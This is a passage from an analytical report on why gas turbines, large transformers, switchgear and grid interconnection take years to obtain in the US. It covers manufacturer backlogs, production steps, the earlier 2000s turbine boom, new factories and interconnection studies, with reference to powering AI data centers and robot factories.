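Final assembly is comparatively quick. At what is now GE Vernova's factory in Greenville, South Carolina, workers stack the rotors and fit them into their casings, and GE Reports describes a test stand that can run a turbine at full load. This work probably takes a few months. The EPRI experts say that manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and fitted these later on site to keep construction on schedule, which suggests that assembly is not the slow step.

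GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that commissioning a heavy-duty turbine on site can take another 18 months. An aeroderivative turbine, a smaller machine derived from an aircraft engine, may need only six. Large plants take longer partly because most are combined-cycle, meaning the turbine's exhaust heat makes steam for a second turbine. *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* (Sahota, 2026) reports that building such a plant to full output often takes two to seven years. Some utilities order the gas turbine alone and plan to add the steam equipment later. They get roughly two-thirds of the power early but burn more fuel per unit of electricity until the steam equipment is running.

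| Step | Time for the work itself | Extra wait in the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor: forging, inspection, machining, balancing | about 1 year | up to 2 years for a press, by one account |
| Blades: casting, machining, coating | several months | total can exceed a year |
| Final assembly and factory testing | a few months | little, if parts are on hand |
| Installation and commissioning | up to 18 months | depends on finding a contractor |

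The rotor and blades can be made at the same time, so a buyer at the front of the line, with parts available, could have a turbine in about 15 months and a working plant in under three years. Mitsubishi's experience suggests this estimate is a little pessimistic. Javier Cavada, who heads the company's power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that new installations took two years just after the pandemic, when few people were ordering. They now take five or more. Most of the increase must be time spent in line for the finished turbine or its parts.

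### The queue at GE Vernova

In July 2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations. Its factories were just reaching an output of 20 GW a year, and at that rate they would need 5.8 years to deliver everything.

The company plans to raise output to 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It gives no figure for 2029, so this schedule assumes 27:

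| Period | Output (GW) | Total delivered since July 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 20 | 30 |
| 2028 | 24 | 54 |
| 2029 | 27 | 81 |
| 2030 | 30 | 111 |
| Early 2031 | 5 | 116 |

The last of the 116 GW would leave the factory a little over four and a half years after July 2026. Raising output by half therefore shortens a new customer's wait by only about a year, because most of the increase comes late.

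Customers can still cancel their reservations by giving up their deposits. If every reservation lapsed, which is unlikely, the factory would clear the firm orders in about two and a half years. GE Vernova says it accepts a firm order only when the customer has a credible schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. It expected firm orders to overtake reservations by the end of 2026.

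GE Vernova signed 20 GW of orders and reservations in the second quarter and 11 GW in the third, according to its October 28 results, as described by Ehsan (2026) in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*. *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors of a slowdown. But the company shipped only 5 GW in the third quarter, so the total under contract still rose to 122 GW, compared with 62 GW a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). At constant output, the wait had lengthened to 6.1 years, or about 4.8 years with the planned expansion. At the present rate of output, the queue would stop growing only if new orders and reservations fell by more than half from their third-quarter level, to 5 GW a quarter.

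In the same quarter, GE Vernova sold its first slots for 2032, although in July it had expected to sell only somewhat more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of the year. Some buyers evidently want a late date, perhaps because their sites, pipelines or contractors won't be ready earlier, so the 2032 sales don't show that new buyers must wait six years.

### Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi and the smaller makers

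Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW in August 2026 and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW during its financial year (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). At that rate, the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, but the company quotes a wait of about three. One likely reason is that output is rising. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW in its latest quarter, and at that pace it would clear the backlog in 2.9 years. It has also added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add another 15. Buyers of medium-sized turbines may wait less than buyers of the largest models. In November, the company's executives said high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

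Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines reached 35 GW in August (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). Its present output is less certain. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* puts world capacity at 67 GW a year and the three big manufacturers' share at about 66 percent, or 44 GW. Subtracting the other two manufacturers' capacity leaves very roughly 9 GW for Mitsubishi, so its backlog would take nearly four years to build. That fits Cavada's statement that the order books are full through 2030. Mitsubishi intends to double its 2024 capacity, but its chief financial officer has cautioned that it won't immediately try to double its orders.

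Smaller manufacturers can sometimes deliver sooner. Modern Power Systems reports that Italy's Ansaldo Energia has won its first order for a new US power plant in more than three decades. It will supply eight turbines for a Texas data center, with the first deliveries due in 2027. At about 80 MW each, the turbines total roughly 640 MW, less than two weeks of GE Vernova's output. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has also entered the US market. BloombergNEF expects Doosan to more than double its capacity by 2030, and Ansaldo and Baker Hughes to grow by 28 percent each.

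The short waits at these companies show how much of the wait elsewhere is time spent in a queue. Buyers can't avoid that queue for long by turning to them, because manufacturers outside the big three have only about a third of world capacity, and some of that is for small industrial turbines.

### Why quoted lead times run from three to six years

| Who gave the figure | When | Wait | What it appears to cover |
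|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | August 2026 | about 3 years | turbine delivery |
| Mitsubishi Power | March 2025 | 3 to 5 years | turbine delivery |
| EPRI | 2025 | over 5 years | a new plant ready to run |
| Mitsubishi Power | June 2026 | 5 years or more | a new installation |
| Wood Mackenzie | April 2026 | 6 years | not stated |

The two 2025 figures come from POWER Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch*, and the Wood Mackenzie figure from EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*.

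Much of the variation in estimated waits depends on whether the estimate ends at delivery or when the plant starts operating. GE Vernova's wait is a little over four and a half years to delivery, but about six years to a working plant once 18 months of installation and commissioning are added. Strazik gave a similar schedule when he said that heavy-duty turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would enter service in 2032 and 2033. Estimates also depend on whether the analyst counts reservations and on the manufacturer. The wait quoted at Siemens Energy is well over a year shorter than the one calculated for GE Vernova.

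An ordinary customer who orders a large gas turbine today waits five to six years before the plant produces power. A customer able to displace others in the queue would wait two to three years.

### Prices and buyers

GE Vernova expects its 2026 gas orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. The company says part of the increase comes from orders for aeroderivative turbines and additional combined-cycle equipment, which raised its average price per kilowatt. Orders in the third quarter of 2026 cost just over 20 percent more than those at the end of 2025, so a good part of the increase came before 2026.

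A complete combined-cycle plant in the United States, of which the turbine is only one part, cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the early 2020s and now costs roughly $2,000 to $2,500. AllMind, a financial news service, also says that costs have doubled since mid-2023. The increase is serious for a utility but small for an AI company, because a gigawatt of AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars with its chips, and the more expensive power plant adds perhaps $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Higher prices have therefore done little to discourage the buyers in the greatest hurry.

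GE Vernova says about 80 percent of gas turbine orders come from traditional customers and 20 percent from data centers. Data centers' true share is higher, because utilities also buy turbines to serve them. Southern Company, for example, has told investors that data centers make up 80 percent of the more than 50 GW of possible new demand in its region. Siemens Energy chief executive Christian Bruch says data centers and the US market have taken so much capacity that many other buyers have put off their decisions. Those buyers may return when slots open up, which would keep the queue long even if AI companies ordered less.

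### The last boom

Manufacturers went through a similar boom between 1998 and 2001, when newly deregulated American power markets attracted companies that built gas plants with borrowed money and sold the output at market prices. World turbine orders reached 108 GW in 2000. The consultant Mark Axford wrote that turbines had become "a form of currency", and slots were so valuable that buyers traded them.

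US developers added roughly 10 GW of gas-fired capacity in 1999 and nearly 60 GW in 2002. Additions were still about 50 GW in 2003, but fell to just over 20 GW in 2004 and around 10 GW by 2006. Wholesale power prices had fallen, gas had become more expensive, and lenders had withdrawn after the energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001. Several plant owners went bankrupt. Turbine manufacturers were left with factories they didn't need, and their parts suppliers merged or closed plants.

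Gas turbine orders were weak for most of the two decades after the earlier boom. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) puts average US orders over the past 20 years below 10 GW a year. In December 2017, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. The head of Siemens Energy's North American business has said that gas turbines "were dead" as late as 2022 and 2023. In 2025, however, US customers ordered 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines, and world orders passed 100 GW, the highest since the peak of the earlier boom.

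This history suggests that the present limit isn't permanent. The steam turbine provides a third of a combined-cycle plant's capacity, so the nearly 60 GW that the United States added in 2002 would have contained about 40 GW of gas turbines. That is 60 percent of what the world's factories can make in a year today. Orders peaked only about two years before new plant capacity did, so the industry was also delivering much faster than it does now.

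It is also why manufacturers are in no hurry to build new factories. A long queue protects a company that remembers 2004. If half of GE Vernova's contracts disappeared, its factories would still have about three years of work. On the July results call, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled the company saying that it might add capacity once orders and reservations exceeded about five years of output. A manufacturer that follows such a rule will have a long queue for as long as demand is strong, regardless of how much its factories could produce.

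### Money or parts

Even so, manufacturers are adding a lot of capacity. BloombergNEF counts 44 assembly plants and expects announced projects to raise their combined capacity from 67 GW a year to 102 GW by 2030, an increase of 52 percent. Luckow, using S&P Global data, expects an increase of only about 30 percent. Even the higher forecast implies growth of about 11 percent a year, which would shorten a five-year wait by only about a year.

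GE Vernova and Siemens Energy could afford to expand much more than they have announced. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. It still had $13 billion in cash, and it says customers' down payments will fund the whole increase to 30 GW. Siemens Energy is spending $1 billion on its American factories. It had a free cash flow before tax of €8.8 billion in its latest financial year and announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

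The supply of parts better explains the pace over the next few years. Strazik told investors that he could see the castings and forgings arriving in 2027 for the increase to 24 GW in 2028. BloombergNEF also finds that the limits now come before final assembly, and its concerns include single-crystal blades, structural forgings, specialty alloys, generators and skilled labor. Nearly all of the new capacity at the big three comes from expanding existing plants.

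Making replacement parts will use some of this capacity. GE Vernova has 325 of its largest turbines in operation or under contract, including 130 already operating. Each one that runs around the clock needs a major overhaul every four years. By the mid-2030s, these overhauls will need many of the same machines and suppliers as new turbines. This gives the company some protection against another bust, since it could use the extra capacity for maintenance.

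The shortage of parts also reflects foundries' caution about expanding. A foundry that adds furnaces for turbine blades needs many years to earn back the investment, and its owners remember the last bust too. Sahota says casting infrastructure takes a decade to build and warns that it could be left stranded if AI's demand for power levels off. A decade looks too long for expanding an existing foundry, given that GE Vernova has already secured much of the supply for a 50 percent increase by 2030. It may be more accurate for a new company, which has to learn single-crystal casting and then convince a turbine maker that its blades are safe. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX and Tesla will probably have to make turbine blades themselves, which would be a good test of that estimate.

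In early 2025, GE Vernova said it could produce at most about 20 GW of gas turbines a year until 2027. It reached that rate in the third quarter of 2026, when quarterly output rose from about 3 GW to 5 GW. To do so, it installed more than 325 new machines and hired workers over a year in advance so that they could train beside experienced staff. It has since announced two further increases. Strong demand can evidently lead an established manufacturer to expand, but each of GE Vernova's increases has taken one to two years of preparation, even though none required a new factory.

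A buyer who guaranteed to take every turbine for the next 20 years would remove the financial risk immediately, but the forges and foundries would still need time to add equipment, train people and test their first parts. How much the guarantee would help depends on how many turbines are needed. Twelve million robots in the high case would need about 35 GW of gas plants, containing perhaps 23 GW of gas turbines. The world's factories could make those in about four months if all other buyers gave up their slots. Doubling world industry would take almost 1,900 GW of gas plants even in the low case. Making their gas turbines would occupy every gas turbine factory in the world for twelve years at the output planned for 2030.

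## Why large transformers and switchgear take years to deliver

A gas turbine cannot send power to a distant factory until a generator step-up transformer raises its output to transmission voltage. In the second quarter of 2025, US buyers waited an average of 144 weeks, almost three years, for these transformers. The factory work usually takes less than three months, and most of the wait is time spent in a queue, as it is for gas turbines. But far more companies make transformers than gas turbines, and at least one in China has reportedly delivered very large units in about a year.

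### What a large transformer does

Alternating current in the first of a transformer's two coils magnetizes the steel core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the second coil. The voltage across each coil depends on its number of turns:

V = 4.44 × f × N × B × A

Here f is the frequency of the current, N the number of turns, B the peak magnetic field in the core and A the core's cross-section. Electrical steel saturates at about 1.7 teslas, so on a 60-hertz grid a core with a cross-section of one square meter gives at most about 450 volts per turn. In the simplest arrangement, a 20-kilovolt coil needs about 44 turns and a 400-kilovolt coil about 880. A thinner core would need more turns and more copper, so the machine is hard to make small. The largest transformers are the size of a two-story house and weigh as much as 400 tons, according to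 Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

Buyers order large transformers to their own specifications. A transformer's voltages must match the lines on either side, and it must limit the current in a short circuit to what the nearby breakers can interrupt. It may also have to fit under the bridges on the way to its site. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation for the US Department of Energy, estimates that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design. Almost every order therefore needs new engineering drawings, and manufacturers have little reason to automate work that changes with each unit.

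### How a factory builds one

Once the buyer has approved the design, workers cut the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. The crystals in this iron-silicon alloy line up along the sheet, so it magnetizes easily in that direction. An insulating coating on each sheet blocks stray currents that would heat the core. *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (Vir 2024), a presentation by the head of engineering at the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha, lists burrs on cut edges among the things to check, since a burr can connect one sheet to the next. Workers stack the sheets with overlapping joints at the corners.

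Other workers wind the coils, guiding paper-covered copper cable into place by hand. The cable's many insulated strands change places along its length so that each carries about the same current. The winding must be tight, because a short circuit on the grid produces forces strong enough to crush a loose coil. Workers then lower the coils onto the core, close its top and connect the leads.

By this point the paper insulation has absorbed water from the air, and damp paper fails at a lower voltage. Workers dry the assembly in a vacuum oven until less than 0.5 percent moisture remains. According to Your Electrical Guide, conventional drying takes more than seven days for a 220-kilovolt transformer and longer for bigger ones. Many factories now heat the assembly with hot solvent vapor, which is faster. Virginia Transformer has three solvent-vapor ovens at its plant in Georgia and sprays hot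 oil, under vacuum, on units too large for them. Workers then quickly lower the dry assembly into its tank, pump out the air and fill the tank with oil, which insulates the coils and carries away heat.

In the test bay, engineers apply voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If the insulation fails, workers may have to drain the tank, take the transformer apart and dry it again. A transformer that passes usually travels without its oil, on a special railcar, trailer or barge. AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* (2025) describes a 174-tonne unit that crossed the English town of Bridgwater with a police escort. At the site, workers refit the external parts, refill the tank with oil and test the transformer again.

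The manufacturer Taishan Transformer gives times for most of these stages, probably for transformers of modest size. The times for drying, new designs and the last two rows are rough estimates.

| Step | Time for the work |
|---|---|
| Design | 1–2 weeks for a familiar type, perhaps 2–3 months for a new large unit |
| Core and coils | 2–4 weeks |
| Drying | several days to 2 weeks |
| Assembly and placing in the tank | 1–2 weeks |
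| Oil filling and testing | about 1 week |
| Transport | 1–8 weeks |
| Installation and site tests | 2–6 weeks |

Taishan's total of 6 to 10 weeks agrees fairly well with the production time of 20 to 80 days in Vir's presentation. Even if Vir means working days, 80 days would be 16 weeks, an eighth of the 128 weeks that US buyers of power transformers were waiting in mid-2025.

The rest of the wait includes time to buy copper, steel and bushings (the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall), as well as time in the queue. Waits before the boom are a better guide to how fast a buyer at the front of the line could get a transformer. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, puts them at 7 to 14 months before the pandemic, including design, parts and an ordinary queue. The boom has therefore added roughly 15 to 22 months to the average US wait.

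### How long buyers wait

The 128-week average comes from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* gives the survey's figure for generator step-up transformers as 144 weeks, while *Mind the gap*, Wood Mackenzie's own summary by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, gives 143. The wait for power transformers had fallen by ten weeks since the previous quarter.

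Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose by 119 percent for power transformers and 274 percent for step-up transformers. Solar and wind farms caused much of the increase in demand for step-up transformers, because each farm needs one. Fortune says demand for them nearly tripled, but a 274 percent increase means it nearly quadrupled. Prices rose by 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for step-up transformers.

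Transformer prices have risen because of higher manufacturers' margins as well as the cost of steel and copper. Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* finds that margins on power transformers quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, to about 20 percent of the price, while prices rose by 70 to 75 percent. Higher margins would then account for between a third and two-fifths of the increase, which suggests that manufacturers profit from long order backlogs.

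Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers in 2025, including imports, would fall 30 percent short of demand. That shortfall equals three-sevenths of a year's supply, so if all the unmet demand had joined the queue, the wait would have grown by about five months every year. But the wait had been roughly level or falling since 2024. Either the estimated shortfall is too large, or many buyers postpone their projects or keep old transformers running instead of joining the queue.

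Surveys and interviews from 2026 suggest that waits have stopped growing but have not fallen much. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (May 2026) gives waits of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. According to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, the same research found that waits in Europe and North America were about twice as long as in 2019, that they had largely stopped growing over the past year, and that the longest could start to shorten within 12 months.

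Others are less hopeful. In January, Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, cited waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) and said the gap between supply and demand was "not really closing". In August, Alimento (2026) reported in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* that some utilities were ordering five years ahead. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, Gordon (2026) expects the US shortage to last through 2030.

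| Period | Wait for a large transformer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 7–14 months | Fayyaz |
| 2024 | about 150 weeks | Schwartz |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks, or 143 for step-up units | Boucher and colleagues |
| January 2026 | up to 40 months | S&P Global |
| May 2026 | over 24 months for the largest | Rystad Energy |

Much of the disagreement over lead times comes from comparing averages with worst cases. A wait of forty months, or about 173 weeks, could easily be one manufacturer's longest in a year when the average was near 130 weeks.

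### Why small transformers became easier to get

Distribution transformers, the small units on poles and concrete pads that lower the voltage for homes and businesses, had a worse shortage, but it has largely ended. Buyers waited more than 100 weeks at the peak in 2023 and 30 weeks on average by the second quarter of 2025, according to *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025).

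Demand for distribution transformers had grown by only 34 percent since 2019. Schwartz explains that many utilities stockpiled pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023 and then needed fewer new ones, which let the factories catch up. Utilities also turned to foreign suppliers, and switching is simpler for a small unit that a utility buys by the thousand. Factories for these smaller units also cost less to build. Central Moloney's distribution transformer plant in Florida cost $50 million, about a ninth as much as the large transformer plant that Hitachi Energy is building in Virginia.

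The improvement doesn't extend to every small transformer. Demand for three-phase pad-mounted units, which serve factories and data centers, rose 77 percent between 2019 and 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expected their shortage to worsen by 2030. A new robot factory would need these units, though they still take far less time to obtain than large power transformers.

### Switchgear and circuit breakers

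When the contacts of a high-voltage circuit breaker separate, current continues to flow through the gap as an arc of hot gas. The breaker must cool and blow out this arc at one of the moments when the alternating current passes through zero, which happens 120 times a second on a 60-hertz grid. Manufacturers enclose the contacts in insulating gas or a vacuum, and they test each design at currents far above normal operating levels.

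In Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey, buyers waited an average of 44 weeks for switchgear, but lead times vary widely by voltage. Power Peak Digest reports 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage systems in 2026, but two to three years for high-voltage breakers in Europe and North America. A power plant connected to the transmission grid needs high-voltage breakers, so a planner who obtained a transformer early might still have to wait for them.

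GE Vernova plans to ship about 10,500 units of air-insulated switchgear in 2026, up from 9,000 in 2025. It has raised output in its existing factories by adding shifts, automating more of the work and reorganizing production. Its grid equipment division, which also makes transformers, had $41 billion of unfilled equipment orders in July 2026 and expected revenue of $14.5 to $15 billion for the year. At that rate the backlog would take about 2.8 years to clear, which is close to the waits buyers report.

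### Electrical steel, winders and test bays

Few steel mills make grain-oriented electrical steel, because the process is slow and exacting. The mill rolls the steel very thin and bakes it for days at around 1,200 degrees Celsius, so that crystals with the right orientation grow and replace the others. Small impurities can spoil the steel.

The United States has one producer of the grain-oriented electrical steel used in transformer cores, Cleveland-Cliffs' Butler Works in Pennsylvania. According to a US government report cited by AVEVA, the mill was outdated and most high-grade imports came from South Korea. Many American transformer makers therefore import their steel or buy finished cores from Canada and Mexico. Core imports passed $40 million a month in 2025, up from $10 million in 2018, when the first steel tariffs made it attractive to import cores instead of steel.

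In October 2026, WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026) reported new funding to expand the mill's output. A month earlier, the startup Flux Steel Works (2026) presented a plant in Ohio where it intends to become a second US producer. Distribution transformers can instead use cores of amorphous metal, which has no crystals. But Schwartz notes that factories cannot make the two materials on the same production lines, so switching would take years.

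This is more a trade problem than a limit on world production, since mills in East Asia produce the steel in large quantities. A wider materials shortage is also possible. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) studies the supply of transformers, converters and similar equipment. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports Yao and Dvorkin's finding that the United States would be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. The shortfall grows to about 25 percent if unstable trading partners supply up to 70 percent less material, and disappears if demand grows only modestly.

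The study also finds that steel and nickel will be nearly impossible to source by 2030. This is hard to believe for ordinary steel, because the world makes almost two billion tons a year and even the largest transformer uses only a few hundred tons.

Skilled labor is a more persistent constraint. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* reports that manufacturers consider the shortage of technical workers one of the largest obstacles to expansion. Winders, the workers who make transformer coils, follow a different drawing for almost every unit, and a mistake deep inside a coil may not show up until the final test. Training new winders takes experienced ones away from some of their own work.

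Ovens and test bays also limit output, because every large unit has to pass through them. If each transformer spent a full week in an oven, Virginia Transformer's three ovens could dry about 150 a year. If each unit needed a week in a test bay, a factory with one bay could finish only about 50 a year, no matter how many winders it hired.

### New factories

Manufacturers have committed almost $2 billion to North American transformer plants since 2023. POWER gives details of most of the projects. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) and *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) cover Hitachi Energy's Mississippi plant, and pv magazine reports the latest figure for Siemens Energy.

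| Project | Cost | First output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $421 million | early 2027 | its first US plant for large transformers |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 | three-phase distribution transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 | the largest US plant for large transformers |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | $528 million | 2029 | double its US output of small and medium power transformers |
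| Hitachi Energy, Quebec (expansion) | C$270 million | not stated | nearly triple the plant's output of large transformers |
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama (expansion) | not stated | 2026 | 30% more US output |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia (expansion) | $40 million | not stated | 70% more output |

New power transformer plants take about three years from announcement to first production. Siemens Energy announced its plant in early 2024, and Hitachi Energy announced the Virginia plant in September 2025 and the Mississippi plant a year later. After first production, these plants will need more time to reach full output. Expanding an existing plant can be much cheaper, and RMI also considers it quicker, because the company already has trained workers, test equipment and customers who trust its products.

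Like turbine makers, transformer companies remember an earlier slump. Schierenbeck says Hitachi Energy invests only where orders or long-term agreements already cover the output. Chopra and Boucher write in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* that a manufacturer can take decades to break even on its investment.

Forecasts of an easier market depend heavily on weaker demand. Wood Mackenzie expected the US shortfall in step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 (47 percent of demand) to 140 in 2030 (14 percent). These figures imply that annual demand would fall from about 1,500 units to 1,000, while supply would rise only from about 800 to 860. Boucher and colleagues mention declining support for renewable energy as one reason for the smaller shortfall. A rapid industrial buildout would raise demand instead, and there would be very little extra supply to meet it.

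### Standard designs, spares and old transformers

Standard designs would save some design time, but the larger benefit would be higher output, because factories could repeat the same work and make more units with the same winders and ovens. Utilities could also use a spare bought for another site. So far, progress is limited to small transformers. American utilities use more than 80,000 configurations of distribution transformers, and in April 2026 the Department of Energy was testing a simpler list with a few volunteer utilities. A single planner building hundreds of similar factories would find standardization much easier, since it could choose the same voltages and layouts everywhere.

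Refurbished transformers can bridge a gap of a year or two, and some developers already rely on them while they wait for new ones. But old units are in limited supply, and most that still work are already in use. Shared spares are limited too. Utilities run sharing programs for emergencies, but a reserve that could replace a few failed transformers would do little for a country trying to double its industry. Gordon recommends helping smaller utilities join these programs, but doubts that the government could build a useful reserve of such specialized machines. The GAO's *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers keeps some utilities from holding any spares.

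### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer uses fast electronic switches to convert the grid's alternating current to a much higher frequency before it reaches the core. At a higher frequency, the core can be smaller for the same voltage and number of turns. Raising the frequency from 60 to 10,000 hertz would reduce the core's cross-section to about one 170th if the magnetic field stayed the same. The real saving is smaller because materials suited to high frequencies carry a weaker field and the switches need cooling. The device can also deliver direct current, which computers and batteries use.

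By July 2026, GE Vernova had built a 5-megawatt prototype of a solid-state transformer and planned to deliver it to a large data center operator by the end of the year. It was also developing a 6-megawatt outdoor version. These could replace some distribution transformers and other equipment inside a data center or factory, but a 500-megawatt power plant would need a hundred of the prototypes, and they don't handle transmission voltages. In 2024, the Department of Energy selected nine projects on solid-state and other new transformers to share a little over $20 million. Superintelligent engineers might improve the designs quickly, but factories would then have to make many more high-power semiconductors.

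### Imports and spare capacity abroad

The United States already imports most of its large transformers, and domestic factories met only 20 percent of demand in 2025. RMI estimates that American-made transformers cost 10 to 25 percent more than imports. Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe supplied 70 percent of US imports of units above 100 MVA. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova took $800 million of US transformer orders that its factories abroad will fill.

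Chinese manufacturers have the shortest reported waits. According to Power Peak Digest, the Chinese manufacturer JSHP Transformer has reportedly delivered 765-kilovolt transformers to the United States in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. Patrick Tarver, an American transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, but JSHP's deliveries make his claim more plausible.

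Many utilities buy only from approved suppliers, even when others could deliver sooner. Approval can require long testing because a failed transformer may shut down a power plant for months. Tariffs and restrictions on Chinese equipment also make imports harder. A government that badly wanted more electricity could change those rules, but it might not want to depend on a rival's equipment during an arms race.

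The world's total transformer manufacturing capacity is surprisingly large. Rystad estimates that about 400 plants can produce 4,700 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) a year, according to Power Peak Digest. (A gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt of transformer capacity.) Companies added 90 GVA of annual capacity in 2025 and expected to add nearly 200 in 2026, growth of only 2 to 4 percent a year.

Power passes through several transformers on its way to a factory, so each gigawatt of new power plants might need 4 GVA of transformers. In the high case, twelve million robots would need 35 GW of gas plants and 140 GVA of transformers, which is about 11 days of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. Doubling world industry would take almost 1,900 GW of gas plants in the low case. The world's factories would need about 19 months to make the transformers for those plants and twelve years to make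 the gas turbines. If solar farms without batteries supplied the same energy, the transformers would take nearly four years to make.

These times are optimistic. They assume that every plant runs at its rated capacity and drops its other customers, but many of the plants cannot build the largest units, and the existing grid needs replacements for transformers that fail. Even if only a quarter of the capacity were available, producing transformers for the first 12 million robots would take about six weeks, plus the months each unit needs for design, parts and shipping.

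## Waiting for permission to connect to the grid

A power plant that has its turbine and transformer still needs the grid operator's permission to connect. In the United States, a typical large plant now takes more than five years to go from application to operation, and very roughly half of that time goes to studies and the wait for them. A robot factory would go through a separate process, run mostly by the local utility. It can be quicker, but in the most crowded areas utilities have quoted waits of up to seven years.

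### How a new power plant joins the grid

The developer applies to whoever runs the local high-voltage grid, which is a regional grid operator in much of the country and a utility elsewhere. The developer submits the plant's site, capacity and equipment along with a deposit, and the project then enters the interconnection queue. *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual count of these projects, describes a series of studies that ends in a contract (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025).

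Engineers begin with a power-flow study. Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so a new plant changes the flow on many lines at once. For any one line, the new flow is approximately

F = F₀ + d × P

where F₀ is the flow without the plant, P is the plant's output and d is the share of that output that ends up on the line. Suppose a line that can carry 500 megawatts (MW) would carry 430 after a neighboring line fails. A 300 MW plant with d = 0.3 adds 90 MW and overloads the line by 20. Engineers repeat the calculation for the hours when the grid is under most strain and for the loss of each important line, transformer and generator, because the grid has to survive losing any one of them.

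A fault study checks what happens in a short circuit. Nearby generators all feed current into the fault, so a new plant can push the total beyond what the existing breakers can interrupt. If a breaker is rated for 40,000 amperes and the new total is 41,000, someone has to replace it, and high-voltage breakers can take two to three years to arrive. Further simulations cover the first few seconds after a fault to check that the generators stay in step.

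Engineers then decide which upgrades would solve the problems and estimate their cost. In most of the country, the developer pays the bulk of it. A developer who accepts the cost signs an interconnection agreement. Construction of the upgrades usually starts only after that, and lenders often want to see the agreement before they finance the plant.

### Why one withdrawal delays other projects

The connection process dates from 2003, when developers proposed fewer and larger plants, according to *Queued Up* (Seel 2025), a presentation from the same laboratory. Most operators studied projects one at a time, in order of application.

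Suppose three 200 MW solar farms, A, B and C, apply in that order to use a line with 250 MW to spare. A fits, but B must pay for a $60 million upgrade, which also makes room for C. If B withdraws, C needs the upgrade and owes $60 million instead of nothing. The operator has to redo C's study and those of every later project that depended on B's upgrade. If C can't afford the bill and withdraws too, the cost and the restudies pass to the next project in line.

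Developers have good reasons to apply for plants they may never build. The cost of upgrades depends on the exact site and on who else is in the queue, and developers can often learn it only by applying. If one site in five is affordable, a developer who wants one plant should apply at about five sites and drop the rest. The extra applications make everyone's study results less reliable, which gives developers more reason to file spares. Rand and colleagues found that more than a third of the withdrawals in 2024 came during or after the last study, when they are most disruptive.

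Much of the queue is speculative, as gas plants show. By August 2026, US queues held 414 GW of proposed gas plants, according to Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks these applications. Even if all were combined-cycle plants, they would need about 276 GW of gas turbines. The three largest manufacturers had only about 220 GW under contract worldwide at the time.

### The queue in 2026

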